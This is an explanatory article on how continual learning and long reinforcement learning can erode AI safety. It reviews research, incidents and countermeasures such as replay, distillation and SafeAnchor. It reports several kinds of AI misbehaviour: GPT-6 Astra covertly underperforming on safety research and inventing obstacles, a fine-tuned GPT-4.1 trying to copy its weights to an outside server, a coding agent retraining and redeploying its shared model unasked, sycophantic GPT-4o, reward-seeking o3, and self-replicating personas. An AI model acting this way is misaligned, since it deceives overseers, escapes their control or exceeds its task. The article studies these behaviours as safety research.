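In a third test, the model predicted from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, a task with a very weak signal. It trained on one year's reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. With GRPO, the model got worse, probably because the rewards were mostly noise. With SDFT, its accuracy on later years rose from a baseline near 50% to about 62%. The test data ended in 2020, so the last of these accuracy figures depend on very few years, and a model that leaned towards one answer could have done well by luck.

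The fourth test was closest to real use. An agent carried out chains of linked tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, written lessons raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 40.0%.

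The comparison, like the sleep experiments, did not measure safety. The closest test was the one on unchanged facts, which also measured whether the model kept something it should keep while learning. SDFT preserved all three subjects in one experiment but lost half its score on unchanged facts in another, so a method's success at preserving skills is poor evidence that it would preserve refusals.

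The team's way of recording results would make the missing test easy to add. After each stage *i*, they measure accuracy on every task *j* and enter it in a table as R(i, j). Forgetting of task *j* after the last stage, *K*, is then

R(K, j) − R(j, j)

with a negative result for a loss. An extra column for refusals of harmful requests, compared with the score before any training, would show whether safety eroded along with everything else.

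### Weights or text

People disagree about whether developers will build continual learning mainly by changing weights or mainly by improving text memory.

Those who expect weight updates soon point out that current models learn quickly from the text in their input but can't add what they learn to the vast knowledge in their weights. A model can rely on notes, as someone with amnesia relies on a diary, but on this view notes mostly let it recombine ideas it already has, while new weights can give it new ones. Teaching a model a whole scientific field by putting the textbooks in its input every time would be very hard. Several research designs now update weights during use, and their supporters think leading companies may adopt something similar before long.

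Forgetting is the main technical obstacle, and experts disagree about how serious it is. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed have an interest in that answer, because they founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues more concretely that large models already go through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage badly damaged the results of the one before. The essay attributes this partly to scale, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. The argument from training stages is also weaker for safety than for skills. Developers usually do much of the safety training near the end, so the success of the whole process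 doesn't show that refusals would survive another stage.

Cost is another obstacle. A provider serves a popular model cheaply by running many users' requests through the same weights at the same time. This is much harder when each user has separate weights, so weight updates may come first to large companies that would pay for a model trained on their own code and documents.

The case for text is that it already works and will improve without any breakthrough. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories that it always keeps in view and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the agent finishes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half lasts

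500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

At the current pace of releases, a new model may be available by then to read and condense the old memories. Developers can also train a model to write better notes by rewarding it when a fresh copy of the model does well with only those notes.

The Berkeley comparison gives some support to learning through weight updates, since the text methods did poorly in most of its settings. But writing useful notes is difficult, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at it. Larger models may be much better; the 32-billion-parameter model did benefit from written lessons.

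A mixture of forms seems most likely. In *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in their series, Subramani and colleagues expect agents to store some memories as text and distil others into weights. They also think it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release agents with unbounded, inscrutable updates. A company might keep such an agent for its own research and release tested snapshots of it. Premise 4 would then be true inside the company but mostly false for the public, unless competition from openly available models led the company to release the agent itself.

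### Which forms the forecast covers

How the forecast applies to a system depends on whether training changes the model's internal computation and whether each update starts from the model produced by the previous one.

| Form of learning | Training changes the internal computation | Updates build on each other | Covered by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, long context, scaffold, tools | No | Not in the weights | No |
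| Weights that reset after each conversation | Yes | No | Only the risk from a single update |
| Adapter retrained from scratch each night | Yes | No | Only the risk from a single, growing run |
| Adapter that continues from the previous night's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monthly version built from the same pretrained model, with safety training last | Yes | No | No |
| Monthly version built from the last release | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with time for tests |
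| Sleep framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it tries to preserve behaviour |

Cartridges are hard to place in the table. The model's weights are fixed, but the trained vectors act on its internal state, as did the learned edits that weakened refusals in Asif and Amiri's experiments. Fixed weights alone therefore don't put a system outside the forecast. However, an operator can remove a cartridge, and damage should not accumulate if each one is trained separately.

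Systems that learn only through text can become unsafe in other ways. An agent might write "this user is authorised to see everything" in its notes and act on it for months. Fine-tuning experiments provide no evidence about how often that would happen. Deleting the note would correct the behaviour, unless someone had already used the notes as training data.

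## What has happened in systems that learn from use or from long training

Premise 4 is that developers will update deployed models in ways that leave the cause of safety erosion in place. The best test of it would be a popular product that keeps learning after deployment and has a public record of its refusals. Cursor's Composer comes closest. Its weights change every few hours in response to users' reactions, but Jackson and colleagues give no refusal figures for it. Most of the other evidence comes from research agents and from OpenAI's accounts of its own models.

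Some of this evidence concerns lost refusals, which the attack success rate (ASR) measures. The rest concerns changed goals, where a model's behaviour across many tasks starts to favour outcomes its developers did not intend. A model with changed goals might still refuse every harmful request in HarmBench.

### Models that set their own training tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had improved themselves by one of three published methods. In Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between creating coding tasks and solving them. In AgentGen, the model generates simulated environments and then planning tasks for them. SEAgent, which operates a computer, identifies the steps where it recently failed and trains on tasks of increasing difficulty. All three methods are closer to learning in deployment than a training run on German summaries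 is, because the system produces its own training material.

Every model that trained on data it had generated did worse on safety tests afterwards. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and measured the share of safe answers on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety fell gradually through the run, and they call the loss cumulative. Twenty measurements per model show a trend much more clearly than the three or five in the chains of fine-tuning runs. However, the run was short, and one of the two models was a plain pretrained version with little safety training to lose.

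AgentGen started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety and which is eight to ten times as large as the models in most fine-tuning experiments. Its score on Agent-SafetyBench, a safety test for AI agents, fell after this further training. The only comparison is between the model before and after this training, so it can't show whether a longer run would have lowered the score further.

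These results weaken the hope that on-policy training would leave refusals alone. Absolute-Zero trains a model on its own attempts, and safety fell anyway.

After self-training, SEAgent carried out harmful or biased instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites. HarmBench would detect the first change but not the second, because in the phishing case the user's request is harmless and the danger comes from the website. The way SEAgent chooses its training tasks may have contributed to these changes. It concentrates on tasks it has failed, and a rule that counts finished tasks treats a refusal as a failure, though it is unclear how often refusals came up in its training.

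Self-training has since become more direct. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters edits its own weights over eight sessions, and its accuracy only rises. Rising accuracy is not evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests, since in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's fine-tuning chains, Llama learned its three tasks while the attack success rate against it went up.

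### Fewer refusals with the same weights

Shao and colleagues also found that an agent came to refuse far fewer harmful requests even though its weights never changed. The agent, which used the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of real software repairs for three rounds and wrote down strategies based on its experience. The team then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code.

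| | Refused | Harmful code produced | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| With the strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% | 25.0% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. Refusals fell by 45 points, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose by only 20, presumably because the agent often tried to comply and failed. Measuring only the ASR would have missed more than half of the change in the agent's willingness to comply.

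Premise 4 is false for this agent under the narrow definition of continual learning, yet the agent became less safe through ordinary work. The forecast from fine-tuning is therefore too narrow to identify all the learning systems that carry risk. The operator can at least undo the damage by deleting the strategies. The cause is uncertain because the comparison was between a prompt with strategies and a prompt without them. Any long text about fixing software might have had the same effect, by making a request for malware look like another engineering job.

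In the same study, agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential security holes in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These figures show that the agents handled tools carelessly, but without a rate from before they started collecting tools, the figures are not evidence that safety behaviour eroded.

### An agent that retrained its own model

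An operator could also end up with a learning system by accident. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which one copy of an open model powered a coding agent and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into kelp, an invented query language. At the start, the application got every test query wrong.

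Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect output and asked it to make the system work, without mentioning training. The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and all future copies of the agent.

The agent could do this because it had access to the weights and training tools and a way to deploy the updated model. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely to when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

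Irregular also showed that an update of this kind can remove a learned refusal, and that the loss then affects every service using the model. In another demonstration, the updated model learned sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. These results show that the damage is possible, but not how often a routine repair would cause it.

The kelp task closely resembles SQL Create Context, the database-query dataset that weakened Llama-2's refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. If an agent made a similar repair every week, each time starting from the latest version, the result would be sequential fine-tuning that no person had decided on. The agent making the tenth repair would run on weights that nine earlier repairs had changed. Premise 4 is about what developers choose to build, but in a system like this an agent can make that choice. The risk mostly applies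 to organisations that host their own models, because a customer who rents a model usually can't give an agent access to the model's weights.

### How users' objections could wear down refusals

In the CodeBot story imagined by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, by contrast, training on users' satisfaction weakens refusals directly. Refused users object that they are security professionals who need the code for a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Many are telling the truth and others are just annoyed developers, so CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate.

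The mechanism would work even if most of the users were lying. A criminal who receives working malware is as satisfied as an honest tester, and the victims of the malware don't rate the conversation. Suppose a satisfied user produces a reward of 1 and a dissatisfied one a reward of 0. Complying then earns more than refusing, whatever share of the users is honest. To give the model a reason to refuse, the developer has to subtract something for harm:

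reward for complying = satisfaction − *c* × probability of harm

If *c* is 50, complying with a satisfied user earns more than refusing only when the chance of harm is below 2%. But somebody has to estimate that chance, and users' ratings contain no information about it.

A small calculation suggests how the decline might look over time. Let *p* be the probability that the model refuses a certain request, and let θ = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) be the internal score that determines it. If the model can only refuse or comply, and learns from its own answers, an average gradient step lowers θ by

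learning rate × *p*(1 − *p*) × (reward for complying − reward for refusing)

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is there because a model that nearly always refuses rarely gives the compliant answer that users would reward. The factor is 0.0099 at a refusal rate of 99% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same feedback has about 25 times the effect at 50%. On these assumptions, the fall from 99% to 90% takes about seven times as many steps as the fall from 90% to 50%.

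So refusals could hold almost steady for a long time and then decline quickly. The model would stop refusing borderline requests first, because it already complies with some of them. Firm refusals could weaken too, because they share weights with the borderline ones. Users' objections may also shorten the slow phase. A user who argues makes the model more likely to comply in that conversation, and training can then reward the compliant answer.

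### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback has already helped make one widely used model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might together have caused the sycophancy.

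According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's offline tests before release did not catch the problem. Some human testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small number of users had good results. Such trials measure things like thumbs-up ratings and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures, so the trials are badly suited to finding this fault.

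The GPT-4o case only partly tests premise 4. Willison (2025) notes that the version in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, so OpenAI was replacing one fixed model with another and could go back to the previous one. The fault was also flattery, not a loss of refusals. The case does support the first half of the CodeBot story, that a model trained on users' approval can learn to seek approval at the expense of other aims. GPT-4o is also a commercial model, far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter models in most fine-tuning experiments.

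### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Flattery is closer to a changed goal than to a lost refusal. A model that flatters users can still pass a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because the flattery appears in other situations, such as when someone asks for an honest opinion of a business plan. Refusal tests can also miss emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

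Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier findings in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. Many of the experiments used openly bad data, such as code with security holes. But innocent-looking data, such as a set of biographical facts that are each harmless alone, can also produce broad misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the easiest way for a model to learn such examples is to become more like the kind of person who would have written them, and that person would behave differently in other situations too.

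A model that learns from millions of users might come across such a pattern by chance, and a filter that checks one example at a time would miss it. This argument is weaker for ordinary use, because researchers usually choose examples that all push in the same direction, while most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with the pattern. Dilution may not be much protection, however. In some experiments, bad examples making up 1% to 5% of the data were enough to make models dishonest in other areas.

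Training can also change how a model acts by changing what it says about itself. In *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to claim that it was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), then observed it in long simulated conversations with access to software tools. Its preferences and actions clearly changed. In the most striking case, it tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, which the control model did not do.

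The effect was much less clear in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both often gave worrying responses, but so did their control versions. Training models to claim superintelligence gave mixed results that puzzled the researchers. Users tell chatbots many different things about what chatbots are, so a model that learned from its conversations might absorb such claims, but the evidence that this would change its actions comes mainly from one model.

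### Incentives that come with the job

A developer chooses the tasks a model trains on before release and can remove those that reward bad conduct, but customers supply the tasks after release. A model that learns from these tasks will tend to adopt whatever behaviour succeeds at them, and some jobs reward bad conduct. For example, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. The developer would not control what a model learned from thousands of such jobs, or how far it applied those lessons elsewhere.

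Shao and colleagues found some evidence for this in agents that learn through memory. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request, and tested seven leading models as the agent. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound, and a service agent began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for, but neither answer would raise the attack success rate (ASR).

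The team wrote these histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 60% is not an estimate of what ordinary work would produce. They saw similar results when an agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated users. But that test used only ten requests at a time, so one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten points.

The argument is weaker for jobs that reward honest work. In coding, for example, tests check whether the code works, although an agent can sometimes cheat on them. A developer could also keep training the model on good conduct while it learns from customers. The strength of the effect therefore depends on how much of the training comes from jobs with bad incentives, and nobody has measured that share for a deployed system.

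### Reflection that persists

Goals can also change in a third way, which doesn't require bad data. An agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, a process the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. People do this when they begin with common-sense morality and end up as utilitarians. The result can be admirable, such as extending moral concern to animals, or appalling, such as deciding to end all suffering by killing everyone.

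The case for expecting it in continual learners has three steps:

1. An agent on a long task has to ask whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, so it gets into the habit of questioning goals.
2. The habit spreads from subgoals to the values behind them, such as why it should always follow its instructions.
3. An agent that learns keeps its conclusions. When a frozen model without memory reasons about its values, the results disappear at the end of the conversation.

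The second step is doubtful, and researchers disagree about it. An accountant can spend years thinking about the best way to file a tax return without asking whether taxes are just. Similarly, a developer might train a model to treat its highest instructions as settled. A firmly trained character might also survive reflection and even become more consistent. This route lacks experimental evidence comparable to the evidence on refusals, so it is much more speculative than the previous two.

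A change in a model's reasons for being honest would also be hard to detect, because the model might give the same answers as before in nearly every test and differ only in the unusual situations where the old and new reasons lead to different actions.

### Spread between copies

Many copies of a model usually run at the same time. If they share a memory or receive the same weight updates, a change in one copy can reach the others. Harmful values might spread better than harmless ones, because shaping what later copies learn helps a copy whose goal is long-term influence, but not one whose only goal is to finish its current task.

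The argument resembles natural selection, and a little arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose that in each round of shared learning, a trait is passed on *k* times as effectively as its absence. After *n* rounds

odds of having the trait = starting odds × *k*ⁿ

If one copy in a thousand starts with the trait and *k* is 2, about half of the copies have it after ten rounds. If *k* is 0.9, the trait slowly dies out. The argument holds only if *k* is above 1, and nobody knows its value for any real system. Developers would reduce *k* by checking what enters the shared memory.

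The most direct demonstration is *persona self replication experiment*, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to support an "Awakened" persona of a kind that circulates in online communities, then let the persona direct its own copying into an unmodified GPT-4o. The persona survived without its original instructions, and the original had difficulty telling the copy from itself. The method also worked on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which comes from a different company. But the researchers supplied the persona, the first set of weights and the means of training, so the experiment is evidence that such copying is possible with help, not that it would start by itself.

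Unwanted behaviour has also spread less deliberately, through text. *Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies from two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that could run commands and communicate with others. The cases include unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* that some OpenAI models in training wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. People can at least find and read such instructions, unlike a change in shared weights.

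### Long reinforcement learning in leading models

Leading models already train on rewards for a long time before release, and deployed models that learn from rewards would continue this kind of training. Two studies from 2026 found that behaviour other than refusal changed as this training went on.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for high marks from its grader, the system that scores its answers. This is normally hard to tell, because a good grader rewards what users and developers want. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions tended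 more towards what they had been taught the grader would reward.

That is a change of goal in the sense used here, and it grew with the amount of training. The run included no safety training, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning easier to see but means a finished product might behave better. The result also depends on beliefs the researchers put into the model. It shows how the model resolves a clear conflict, which may be rare in ordinary use.

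OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, concerns GPT-6 Astra, a model much closer to the current frontier. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in some safety research. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

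Astra's behaviour is almost the opposite of the safety erosion that fine-tuning experiments measure. The model stopped helping without admitting it, rather than becoming too willing to help. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and a low attack success rate would not have revealed it. The poorer work went together with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks.

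Neither study involved learning after release, so they support premise 4 only indirectly. But they show that long reinforcement learning can change what a large commercial model works towards, even when its developer controls the tasks and the rewards. In a system like Composer, users' reactions become part of the reward. A model that had learned to do what its grader favours would then do whatever pleases the user at that moment, which is what went wrong with GPT-4o.

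## Countermeasures when updates never stop

Premise 5 is that countermeasures and tests will not keep pace with the updates. Developers currently do safety training near the end of training, so little training follows that could undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in Subramani and colleagues' series, calls this a "last-mover advantage". A model that keeps learning has no last training run, so its developers would have to build protection into every update, repair the model between updates, or find safety training that lasts.

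### Replay

For replay, which mixes in stored examples of good behaviour, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models to minimise

loss = error on the new task + β × error on the stored examples

Both errors are the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. They set β, the weight on the stored examples, to 1. They stored 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers, and shuffled all 500 into the 5,000 examples for each task.

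The table gives the results after three tasks, averaged over three task orders. It includes distillation, which used the same 500 examples in a different way.

| Training method | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: over-refusal (OR-Bench, XSTest) | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal (OR-Bench, XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0%, 4.8% | 5.8% | 72.4%, 4.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9%, 2.8% | 38.3% | 11.1%, 3.5% |
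| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4%, 28.0% | 1.2% | 77.2%, 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1%, 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9%, 4.5% |
| Replay and distillation | 7.1% | 60.5%, 17.3% | 1.4% | 72.3%, 10.5% |

Replay almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused about two thirds of the harmless OR-Bench requests, up from 13.0% originally. Scores on the three tasks were about the same with every method, so a developer who looked only at the attack success rate (ASR) and the task scores would have missed the increase in refusals.

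Replay made Mistral better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more likely to refuse. If every answer not judged harmful counts as a refusal, Mistral's sensitivity, which measures this ability, rose from 1.1 to 1.9 with the OR-Bench requests and from 1.6 to 2.9 with the XSTest requests. Llama's rose from 1.0 to 1.5 with OR-Bench but fell from 3.2 to 2.9 with XSTest.

Developers can partly control over-refusal by changing the mix of stored examples. In two orders on Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined replay with distillation and raised the share of harmless requests among the stored examples from 30% to 50%. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, while the ASR rose from 6.7% to 7.9%.

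Replay is practical to repeat with every update, but it might work less well over time. Each run goes through the 500 examples three times, so after a hundred runs the model would have seen each one 300 times and could have memorised them. If so, the error on the stored examples would be close to zero, and replay would hardly change the weights and do little to protect refusals of requests unlike the stored ones. Regularly replacing the examples should help, though somebody has to write or check the new ones.

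Results from a longer chain are less encouraging. Guo and colleagues mixed 10% safety data into each of their five domains as a baseline for their own method, about the same share as in the three-task experiments. The safety score still fell from 91.4 to 50.9, while without any defence it fell to 24.9. The result may look so much worse because their score also measures truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusals don't cover.

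### Distillation from the original model

To make the model match its original outputs on the stored requests, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado minimised

loss = error on the new task + α × average of (current logit − original logit)²

A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers recorded the original model's logits on the stored examples once, before any fine-tuning, and set α to 1.

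Distillation preserves the original model's behaviour, good or bad, so Llama kept its high over-refusal on OR-Bench and Mistral still answered nearly half the harmful requests. It is the more attractive of the two methods if developers are satisfied with the model they tested, but it can't make up for poor safety training.

Because the teacher is always the original model, copying errors are less likely to build up over many updates than in the sleep framework. But a fixed teacher becomes outdated. If the developer later decides that the original model refused too many medical questions, distillation will keep restoring those refusals until somebody records new outputs for it to match.

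### Defences tested on a single run

Alssum and colleagues compared a wider range of defences on their safety-trained Llama-2-7B. They tested each defence after one fine-tuning run, so their results show how much it reduces the initial loss of safety but not whether it keeps working over many updates.

| Defence | ASR after maths | ASR after film reviews | ASR after programming | Maths problems solved |
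|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Distillation on stored safety examples (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Distillation on the new data only (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Correcting conflicting gradients (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Merging models after training (MagMax) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |

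EWC adds a penalty to the task loss:

penalty = ½ λ × sum over all weights of (importance × (new value − old value)²)

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates the importance of each weight, meaning how strongly the safety loss depends on it. It does this for each weight separately, so it may miss combinations of weights that do damage together. With EWC, the attack success rate was still 44.8% after fine-tuning on maths. The methods that used stored safety examples did much better. They lowered the maths score by two or three points on 500 test problems, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

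LwF would suit an operator who doesn't want to maintain a safety dataset, because it instead matches the safety-trained model's internal state on the new task's examples. It also caused little over-refusal. But its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.7% to 55.6% when the share of harmful examples in the maths data rose from 10% to 20%. DER's ASR was only 4.8% even with 30% harmful examples. LwF would be a risky choice for an operator who trains on users' conversations and can't be sure what share of them is harmful.

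DER also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When 10% of the maths data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless test requests, compared with 1.3% without a defence and 3.0% with LwF. DER needed little stored data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### Keeping updates out of safety-relevant directions

A-GEM and SafeAnchor both change the gradient before the training program uses it. Let *g* be the gradient on the new task and *s* the gradient on the stored safety examples. If *g* · *s* is negative, a step that improves the task would make the safety loss worse. A-GEM then replaces *g* with

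g′ = g − (g · s ÷ s · s) s

which removes the conflicting part. The correction works only to a first approximation. At a minimum of the safety loss, *s* is zero, so A-GEM finds no conflict even when an update is about to move the weights along a sharply curved direction.

SafeAnchor, the method that Guo and colleagues developed, starts from the directions in which the safety loss seems to curve most. If the columns of a matrix *V* are those directions, the corrected gradient is

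g′ = g − VVᵀg

In a model with two weights, for example, suppose the only sensitive direction is a change in the first weight. A task gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the model learns only through the second weight. The full procedure is:

1. Before the first new domain, use 500 safety examples to estimate the sensitive directions in each layer.
2. While training on the domain, remove the part of each task gradient that lies in those directions. In layers that matter less for safety, keep a fraction of it.
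3. Add a small penalty when the model's token probabilities on safety examples move away from those of the previous version.
4. After the domain, give the model a probe set of 200 HarmBench requests. If its refusal rate is below 95% of the original rate, train for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and data from the domain, then test again. If it is still too low, add one more block of repair.
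5. Estimate the sensitive directions again on the changed model, and merge them with the old ones.

With the defence, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 81.6 after fine-tuning on five domains. Without a defence, it fell to 24.9. The average score on the first three domains' tasks was 61.4, only 1.3 points lower than with plain LoRA. The full procedure took about 1.3 times as long as plain LoRA, an increase a developer could easily accept.

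When Guo and colleagues removed every sensitive part of the gradient, the score after three domains was 79.6. When they kept some of those parts, the score was higher, at 82.4, even though this looser rule should protect safety less. They don't explain the difference.

They also did not measure over-refusal. Refusal counts for a third of their safety score, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would score better on that part. Results from a related method, SafeLoRA, suggest that this is a real concern. SafeLoRA corrects the weights after training, using the difference between a model's safety-trained and plain pretrained versions to decide which changes to allow. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to Llama's three-task chains, the ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 11.1% to 43.7%.

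Both of those figures lie between the fine-tuned model's and the original's, so SafeLoRA may have worked partly by undoing the fine-tuning. The results on Mistral fit this. In one order, a setting that corrected every update brought the ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, almost exactly its value before fine-tuning, while gentler settings had little effect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how well the corrected models still performed the new tasks.

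### How long SafeAnchor would last

SafeAnchor lost 9.8 points in five updates, or 1.96 points per update. If the score kept falling in a straight line, it would reach half its original value after

45.7 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 23 updates

A company that taught its model a new subject every month would reach that point in about two years. A system that updated every five hours, as Composer can, would reach it in under five days. That comparison is unfair, though, because each of SafeAnchor's updates was three passes through 5,000 examples on a new subject. If each update instead kept a constant 97.8% of the previous score, the score would halve after 31 updates.

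There are reasons to expect the decline to speed up, although a straight line fits the five measurements well. If updates keep pushing the weights in the same direction, the curvature of the safety loss makes each update more damaging than the last. The sensitive directions also change as the model learns. After three domains, their average cosine similarity with the original directions was 0.82. The safety score was 85.2 when Guo and colleagues re-estimated the directions after each domain, and 80.1 when they didn't. Merging keeps only about eight directions per layer, so it could eventually discard directions that mattered early on.

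Guo and colleagues warn that a long series of updates could use up all the directions in which the model is still free to learn. The layers they analysed have 131,072 dimensions, so there would be room for more than 16,000 updates even if each one used up eight new directions and none ever became free again. But far fewer directions may be useful for learning, and the model could run short of those much sooner.

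The safety scores after code, finance and science were 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6, all below the 95% threshold (86.83 in the paper) at which the repair step should stop any further decline. Most likely, the repair responds only to refusals, while truthfulness and bias also affect the safety score and can get worse without triggering it. But the paper calculates the threshold from the overall score of 91.4, which makes this explanation less certain, and it gives no repair figures for the last two domains.

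If that explanation is right, the line may combine refusals that hold steady with other safety behaviour that keeps declining. An operator would then need a separate probe for each behaviour worth protecting.

### Retraining between updates

Developers could also make repair a routine part of each update, whether or not a test has found a problem. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a little character training, which teaches a model the values and manner its developer wants, before each day's redeployment. Its example seems to be Cursor's loop for Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe no character training in that loop, but the obvious place for it is between calculating the new weights and testing them.

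Regular repair can turn a steady decline into a stable loss. Suppose each update costs *d* points of safety, and the retraining after it then recovers a fixed share *r* of the total gap between the model and the original. The gap settles where the two effects balance:

stable gap = (1 − r) × d ÷ r

With a loss of 1.96 points per update, the model would stay about 2 points below the original, however many updates followed, if retraining recovered half the gap each time. If it recovered a tenth, the gap would settle at about 18 points. Partial repair can therefore limit the loss, provided it keeps working after each update.

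The SafeAnchor repairs are a small test of this assumption. They happened three times in fifteen updates and on average raised the probe score from 86.2 to 88.9, closing about half the gap to 91.4. Longer repair achieved little more. In the two runs that needed repair after code, 400 steps brought the score to 89.1 and 800 steps to 89.2, while performance on the new domains fell by up to 1.4 points. This kind of repair seems unable to recover some of the loss. If every update leaves even a little damage that retraining can't recover, the gap will keep growing.

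The right kind of retraining is also hard to choose. Training on requests that resemble the failed tests can improve the test score without making the model safer in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests that put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented dilemmas where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training on similar dilemmas reduced bad behaviour in those tests but not in separate automated audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A daily repair aimed at whatever the probe set measured could have the same effect.

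Character training may also work less well on models that learn a great deal after release. It may work well today because the model has already learned from human writing what words like "honest" mean and how an honest person behaves, so a few thousand examples can train it towards that kind of character. The further its weights move from that starting point, the less reason we have to expect the same examples to work. No experiment in small models has gone far enough to test this, because a few rounds of fine-tuning leave most of what a model has learned intact.

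### Undoing updates

When repair fails, an operator can go back to an earlier version, but the model then loses what it learned after that version. With a new version every five hours, a fault that took two weeks to find would have 67 later versions built on it. If the operator had kept the training data, they could start again from the last good version with a better method, but they would have to repeat two weeks of training.

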